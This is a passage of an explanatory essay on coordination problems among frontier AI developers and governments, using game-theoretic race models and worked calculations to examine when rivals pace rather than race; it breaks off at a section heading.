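# Coordination among AI developers and states: what is understood, why current mechanisms fall short, and what research would improve them

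## The coordination problem and what it would mean to understand it

In a coordination problem, several parties could all do better by adjusting their behaviour to one another, but each has reason not to move alone. In the development of artificial intelligence (AI), the parties are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), and the governments that might regulate or sponsor them. Many people on both sides want advanced systems to arrive more slowly, or with more testing before release, but few of the companies or governments are willing to go first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

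Coordination here means that two or more actors adjust what they do in response to what the others do or promise, with or without a formal agreement. Racing means developing as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work. Pacing means limiting the speed of capability development, though not necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### Who has to coordinate with whom

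Relations between developers have had the most attention. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) models companies that each value first place over second and second over third. If one company cuts its safety spending to go faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have reason to cut too. If they all do, their places stay roughly the same but their products are riskier. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason the same thing doesn't happen there is that regulators, courts and customers make a safety failure expensive for the firm that causes it. They expect those pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster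 would cost more than any company could pay.

Unlike a rival company, a government can change the incentives to race through fines, licences or liability. But it has to learn about AI systems largely from the companies that build them. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator that cannot assess the risk may be too strict or too lax, and AI companies can generally relocate if they dislike the result. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models built around simple games, treats regulator and firm as unequal in power but in fundamentally similar positions, since each must decide whether to cooperate while unsure what the other will do. This is a fair first approximation, but it leaves out the regulator's power to change the rules.

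No authority can enforce a bargain between states. Leaders also cannot bind their successors to one, and many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of these problems. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), every major power professes support for "responsible AI", but the idea of a race for national security leads each to delay or weaken concrete limits.

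These relations overlap. In the role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races broke out between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. "Arms race" is a poor name for this competition as a whole. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, although they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses.

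### Two games

Suppose two developers or two states, A and B, each choose once whether to race or to show restraint, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome, A's first and B's second. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which intends them only to show which outcomes each side prefers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.

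| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. Mutual racing is the table's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither actor can gain by changing only its own. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

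The result depends on the 4, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think proponents of racing set it too high. Proponents expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would provide one. A rival could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They lower the 4 to 3, so a side whose rival holds back does equally well whether it races or holds back too.

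The payoff for racing alone could fall further, to 2, perhaps because the lone racer bears the accident risk it creates. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first.

Jervis describes this game with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter wants to stay as long as the others do, but may leave first if he expects them to leave. Political scientists also call this an assurance game, because each player needs assurance that the others will cooperate.

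Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint still yields 3p, but racing yields 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is exactly one point more whatever p is. In a single play of that game, A therefore does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain.

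Even in the stag hunt, two sides that privately prefer restraint may still race. A has to know that B prefers restraint, and B has to know that A knows this. Otherwise B may expect A to race out of fear, and race first. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him. He also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It describes what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favours building and omits the possibility that neither would build.

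A promise helps only if it is a credible commitment, one that others have reason to believe will hold even when the party that made it would do better to break it. "We will restrain if you do" is easy to believe in the stag hunt, because keeping the promise is also the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma the same promise gives little assurance, because the speaker gains a point by breaking it.

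Verification is checking, by methods the other side accepts, whether a promise or rule is being kept. Enforcement is penalizing breaches. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction, with verification supplying information about the other side and enforcement changing the payoffs. The two depend on each other, as the prisoner's dilemma above shows. Racing scores one point more than restraint there, so a penalty of more than one point makes restraint the better choice if it is certain to be applied. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed two points.

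### What an understanding would have to deliver

Understanding the problem scientifically takes more than two small tables. It means being able to say which game the actors are in, when restraint holds, what each proposed mechanism changes and by how much, and what we should expect to observe if these answers are right. The answers must be specific enough to be proved wrong.

It remains an open question whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Anthropic's own words suggest a stag hunt. In a June 2026 paper, it offered to slow down or pause only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. That offer is weak evidence, though,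 because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make it, since it gains from its rivals' restraint.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives the game two states face from how far one leads, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control of the technology would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build it. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the feared harm from losing control is very high, both states pause without any agreement. When it is low and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the game is either a stag hunt or one in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. Two analysts who disagree only about how bad losing control would be can therefore disagree about which game the states face, and so about whether diplomacy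 could change the outcome. The paper also points out that states act on the harm they perceive, so the game depends partly on what officials believe.

Some races fit neither table. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In a single round, each gets 2 if both play unsafe and only 1 if both play safe, so both prefer to race, a structure known as deadlock. This changes when risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair comes out ahead once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent. Below that figure, the players see no shared interest in safety, so a treaty between them would fail.

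Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists conditions that affect whether restraint holds: the payoffs, the prospect of meeting again, and the ability to tell cooperation from defection. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a breach later. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reviews the theorems behind this result, which require that players care enough about the future and that breaches come to light. Neither condition is guaranteed in AI. Askell and colleagues note that if progress is very rapid, the contest comes to resemble a game played only once. Payoffs also don't always determine the outcome. In the dynamic model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a middle range of risk.

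The size of each effect is the least understood part of the problem. Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: more confidence that others will, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from restraining alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others' restraint, and a larger loss when everyone races. Jervis had much the same list for states forty years earlier. Both lists give the direction of each effect but not its size. The sizes are easy to calculate with made-up numbers. Suppose some arrangement raises the payoff for restraining alone in the stag hunt above from 0 to 0.5. The confidence each side needs in the other's restraint then drops from one half to one third. Doing the same calculation for a real arrangement, such as an inspection scheme, would require estimates of what a company stands to lose by pausing for six months while a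 rival does not, and how far inspections would shift its expectations.

An account of the coordination problem should also make predictions that could prove wrong. One that calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma when companies race and a stag hunt when they hold back would fit either outcome, so it explains neither. Fudenberg and Koh's model is easier to test. It implies that pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer a company can hide a new capability from its rivals, and researchers could look for cases where it does not. Dasdan's "Tragedy Index" ranks the governance of transformative AI as a worse coordination failure than climate change or nuclear weapons, but this is harder to test because the scores are his own assessments. He calls the index heuristic.

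*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the two games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that better models of how agreements are enforced without a world government would explain more. Askell and colleagues concede several gaps in their own version. Companies can invest more or less in safety instead of simply cooperating or defecting, they can fall short without meaning to, and it may be unclear to everyone whether a company has kept its word.

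### Does safe deployment depend on it?

One view is that nobody can deploy advanced AI safely until the coordination problem is understood. The two parts of this claim need separate support.

The first part is that safe deployment requires coordination. One developer's safeguards do not bind its rivals, and a large enough accident would harm careful developers as well as careless ones. State lawmakers made the strongest version of this claim in a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view from the limits of safety research. Much of it tests for dangerous capabilities, and finding one is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. An older, milder version treats coordination as valuable but not indispensable.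 *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 strategy meeting, argued that early progress on coordination would allow more time to solve the technical problems.

The second part of the claim, that coordination requires scientific understanding, has weaker support. People often cooperate without a theory of how they do it. Dasdan cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage shared resources when groups are small, boundaries are clear, monitoring is possible and penalties are graduated. Those communities did not need game theory first. The usual reply is that they could learn from their failures, while a failure with advanced AI might not leave room for a second attempt. Anthropic has also warned that a unilateral or poorly coordinated slowdown could backfire, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated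 plan to halt development*. No one knows how much understanding would be enough to avoid that, and the strength of the claim depends on the answer.

A rival view is that careful leaders can make deployment safe without any agreement. Ordinary incentives already make companies somewhat careful, and better liability law or regulation could make them more so, as it has with medicines. A front-runner with a comfortable lead also has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Leading may even improve safety research. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present this argument, researchers learn most about controlling powerful systems by studying them, and such systems may eventually do much of the safety research themselves. They reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. They also doubt that a lead would last,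 because AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, which is too low to keep out a determined state. The disagreement depends mainly on how long a careful leader can stay ahead and how much damage a careless follower can do.

Other critics accept that agreements would change behaviour but object to who would benefit, and some of them are concerned about foreign adversaries. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over 53 billion dollars on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This objection to a unilateral pause corresponds to the 0 in the table. It applies to a mutual pause only if China would cheat and the United States would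 not find out in time, so its strength depends largely on how good verification can be.

The same suspicion falls on incumbents, the companies already in front. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for warning of disaster and then racing ahead, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said that the company wanted people discussing a pause it did not plan to take, as Outlook Business reported. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars, only days before its call for a pause. None of this refutes the case for pacing, since a company can have a selfish motive and still be right about the risk. But the worry about incumbents doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Askell and colleagues observe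 that firms in a price war also face a collective action problem, but the public is glad when they fail to solve it, and antitrust law exists partly to stop them from solving it. Much would depend on the terms of any agreement, since a cap on the largest training runs would mainly bind the leaders, while an expensive licence would burden newcomers most.

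## What game-theoretic models say about when rivals slow down

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side has only two moves. A real developer decides how much to spend on safety and how fast to go, usually with some idea of how close its rivals are. Formal race models include these choices. They take the danger of AI as an input rather than estimating it. They can show how large that danger would have to be, and how much rivals would have to know about each other, before slowing down becomes the sensible choice.

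### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

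A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains by undercutting when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the follower this incentive, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

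With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could win only by dropping its safety level to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a payoff of just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

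The leader therefore accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster to hold off a rival that never overtakes it. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 percent. This somewhat supports the view that a front-runner with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. But how large a lead is comfortable depends on how much the rivals dislike the idea of losing to each other. Between bitter rivals, with e = 1, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of only 0.2.

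### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that openness about capabilities often increases the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities gains little from cutting safety, because the small gain in speed probably won't decide the race. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only when all the teams are weak. Making every team's capabilities public is usually more dangerous, because two strong teams that learn they are evenly matched will both cut safety. But at an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 67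 percent risk of disaster with public information and 78 percent with private information.

This result would weaken the case for AI companies publishing their progress, but it assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same model. Its parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably better performance wins. A side that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

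Public information is then safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut more corners. When luck matters a lot, the first effect outweighs the second. Not knowing a rival's progress can also cause a race that would not otherwise have happened. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

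Whether openness helps in AI would then depend on how decisive the AI race is, which no one has estimated. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If AI progress comes mostly from scaling up known methods, the race may be highly decisive, which would make publishing capabilities risky. If progress depends on unpredictable new ideas, the race is less decisive and publishing is less risky.

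Some models allow the loser of a race, not just the winner, to cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side's caution protects everyone and each would rather leave it to the other. These models seem closer to AI, where the company in second place also has a powerful system. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy risky technologies, a laggard often waits until it has caught up before using one if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

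### More than two rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete for the prize. On this account, an executive who warns about AI while building it is not necessarily a hypocrite, and self-interest may lead them to want rules that bind everyone.

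Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below the critical market size they also let firms spend more on safety, so limiting computing power could backfire there. A public project that put safety first could make private firms more careful, as could a slowdown by one firm if its rivals believed it.

The effect of adding competitors is unsettled. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams also reduces the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. An argument for merging AI companies on safety grounds therefore needs more than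 the general claim that competition is dangerous.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances of winning it.

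Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total risk built up over the period, before a lab accepts it. If one rule slowed every lab equally, the only loss would be delayed earnings, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month, so a hazard cut of that size would be enough. With three labs, one deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, so it requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 percent. It would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. It therefore refuses any delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

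| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three racing labs spend exactly half their computing power on research. As Gan acknowledges, these assumptions are part of the reason the prize accounts for most of the gap between racing and coordination. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, the prize's share of the gap falls from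 65 percent to 44, averaged over the two ways of calculating it. The common rule is also much stricter than "pacing" suggests, because labs that spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research have nearly stopped it.

Gan's paper compares restraint by one lab with a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the others slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule achieves. When the labs are roughly level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hope that one firm's restraint will spread therefore looks most plausible with two firms and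 quickly becomes less plausible as more join.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, would not slow the race because it leaves speed to each lab. The conclusion about the accord follows from its terms. The conclusion about pledges depends on the strong assumption that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so no lab can react when a rival breaks its pledge. In a model where firms can react, pledges sometimes hold.

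### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

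In this model, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A firm paces when it moves at speed g, the rate at which safety improves.

A firm that slows from 1 to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows as well, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, because the rival now eats into its profits more slowly. Slowing together therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β), while slowing alone costs (1 − g)α. In return, the firms escape the hazard. That gives two cut-offs:

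- **Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β).** Slowing isn't worth it even if both firms do it. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- **Hazard between the cut-offs.** Slowing together is worth it and slowing alone isn't. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.
- **Hazard above (1 − g)α.** A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows would do better to ease off anyway. Racing in all circumstances stops being an equilibrium, and pacing remains one.

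In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing without a contract. Both pace as long as neither has raced, and if one does, both race from then on. The prospect of a permanent race deters each firm from racing first.

When the hazard grows with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the changing one does. In one of their illustrations, the hazard rises from zero to about 3.2 after one time unit of racing, but the effective hazard is only 0.9 because the firms heavily discount the later, more dangerous period.

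The effective hazard therefore measures lost profit and is a poor guide to how likely disaster is by a given date. In that illustration, the chance of disaster within one time unit is about 80 percent, compared with 59 percent under a constant hazard of 0.9. The firms would behave the same way at the safety threshold in both cases, but the public would surely care about the difference.

Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both make pacing easier to sustain. So does patience, if the hazard grows during the race. A dangerous enough technology therefore leads the firms to pace, but when the hazard is just under the lower cut-off, they never stop racing and disaster still comes eventually.

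### A worked example

This original calculation uses the values from the same illustration by Fudenberg and Koh but keeps the hazard constant above the threshold, so the steps are easy to check. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard be 0.9. The firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold, each earning profits at a rate of 1.

The lower cut-off is (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the upper cut-off is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.0. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so racing and pacing are both possible.

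If both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at a rate of 0.5 and is discounted at a rate of 3 is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40.

If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, and the hazard effectively adds 0.9 to the discount rate. Racing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, then resumes the race once the rival has caught up. It gets 0.345 if it races throughout, and this small difference is enough to keep it racing.

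Racing is certain to end in disaster, most likely within the first time unit. Yet the firms value it at 0.345, only 14 percent less than the 0.40 they assign to permanent safety. The difference is small because they discount the future heavily and count only their own profits.

Starting exactly at the threshold makes pacing much more attractive. If the firms are already above it, they have to pause until safety catches up. Their profits don't grow during the pause, and in this model the systems they have already built stay dangerous. A wait of length w is worth (1 − e^(−3.9w))/3.9 + 0.4e^(−3.9w), where 3.9 is the discount rate plus the hazard. This falls below the 0.345 from racing once w passes about 0.12 time units, so two firms that would have paced from the start will race if they begin discussions slightly too late.

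That result depends on where the danger comes from. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that only *developing* the technology is dangerous, so stopping ends the risk at once and even a late stop is worthwhile. Gan's baseline splits the danger evenly between having a powerful model and training a stronger one. Anyone proposing a pause needs a view on this, because a pause does much less good if most of the risk comes from models that already exist.

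### How long a firm can hide its progress

The threat to race in response works only if a firm finds out that its rival has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a disclosure lag, L, between reaching a capability internally and deploying it. A new model earns money and creates risk only once it is deployed, which is also when the other firm learns of it. The other firm's response then takes another L to reach the market, so for a period of length L, the cheating firm's products improve at full speed while the other firm's improve at the agreed pace.

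With the numbers above, the cheat's profits grow during that period at a rate of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce their value at a rate of 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, so the value of each moment's profit falls at a net rate of 3.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. The period contributes (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4.

After that, both firms race. A race is worth 1/2.9 for each unit of current profit, and profit at that point is worth e^(−2.4L) in today's terms, so this part contributes e^(−2.4L)/2.9. Added together, cheating is worth about

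0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no disclosure lag, the payoff from cheating is 0.345, the same as in an ordinary race, so cheating gains nothing. With an endless lag, it is 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Cheating and pacing have equal payoffs when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives a lag of L = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61 time units. Pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than this. After a lag of that length, a cheat has built a lead of about 0.3 units of capability, which makes its profits about 36 percent higher than in a level race for as long as the race lasts.

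Repeating the calculation for other hazards shows how sensitive the limit is.

| Hazard | Value of racing (pacing = 0.400) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | no limit |

The speed of safety progress matters about as much. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.25. Raising g to 0.6 removes the limit, because the upper cut-off drops to 0.8.

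Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company. Judging from the table, this would probably help most toward the center of the middle range, where halving the lag could decide whether an agreement holds. Even a short lag is too long near the bottom of that range, and almost any lag is short enough near the top.

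However, a shorter lag does not get firms to start pacing. If there is any lag, both firms racing is still an equilibrium, whatever the hazard. As in the stag hunt, firms that expect each other to race will race, however good the monitoring is.

*Racing to Ruin* examines what firms expect of each other. In its model, stopping is permanent, news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Its main result on trust applies when both firms would like to stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

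Faster monitoring can also do harm in that model. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is intermediate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information is usually dangerous, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it usually helps, and Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer in each of their papers. The results differ partly because the models cover different kinds of information. In the two older models, rivals learn how capable the other side is, and may find that they are neck and neck. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they learn what the other side is doing and can punish it. An evaluator who could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace,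 without revealing exactly how strong its models were, might provide the benefit with less of the danger. None of these papers models that arrangement, and it may be hard to achieve, because the natural way to judge a company's pace is to look at how capable its models are.

Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. Because all the labs then work from the same frontier, none can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger that it bears in full. With no contest to win, the labs slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement. Gan calls this an ideal form of open source and notes that real releases are late and incomplete. The model also ignores the fact that releases reach foreign rivals.

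### How far to trust the assumptions

With only two players, Fudenberg and Koh's threat is simple, since each firm knows whom to watch and whom to punish. With five developers in two countries, punishing one cheat means starting a race that also hurts the developers that kept their word, so they may hesitate to do it. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop by a certain point extends to any number of firms, but it holds only if every stop is instantly visible and every firm is certain that the others are rational, and a newcomer that never agreed to anything meets neither condition.

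The second assumption is that safety improves on its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, g is fixed and takes no resources from anyone. In reality, AI companies do much of the safety research, and they can neglect it when they are in a hurry. In Gan's model, if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. When Gan makes safety research more productive, the labs offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster.

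Better safety research encourages pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model and racing in Gan's because the two models assume it has different effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the speed at which firms can go without any risk, so they give up less by pacing. In Gan's, it makes going fast less dangerous. Real safety research presumably does some of both, and it would be worth knowing the proportions before counting on it to slow anyone down.

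The least realistic assumption may be that the firms agree about the risk. Suppose that in the worked example one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm thinks racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.4) = 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing, so it will race even if it knows that its rival will see it immediately and race too. It races because it thinks the danger is too small, not because it fears cheating, so neither trust nor monitoring can fix this. Polborn's result about the most reckless player is similar, since the most optimistic player determines how fast everyone goes. Evidence about the risk could do more here than any inspection scheme, if both firms accept that evidence.

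Last, Fudenberg and Koh count disaster only as lost profit. They say that pacing would be easier if firms took any of the wider harm into account, and a small amount may be enough. Suppose the hazard is 0.4, which is in the racing-only range, and a firm also suffers a loss at the moment of disaster equal to K time units of its current profits. It might fear legal liability, or its leaders might not want to kill people. Racing is then worth (1 − 0.4K)/2.4. Once K passes 0.1, this is less than the 0.40 from pacing, so both firms would prefer to pace. Counting only lost profit helps show that even selfish firms sometimes cooperate, but it probably makes the racing-only range look too large.

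Fudenberg and Koh also require the discount rate r to exceed α − β, the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, so that the value of an endless race stays finite. If racing doubled profits every year, the discount rate would have to be above 69 percent a year, far more than companies normally use. The worked example has a similar problem. If its time unit is a year, the firms value a dollar of next year's profit at five cents. If the unit is ten years, their profits grow by only about 10 percent a year in an all-out race. Neither seems to fit the AI industry, so the 0.61 can't be meaningfully converted into months. The direction of the effects still carries over, as does the existence of a limit on the lag in the middle range.

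### What nobody has measured

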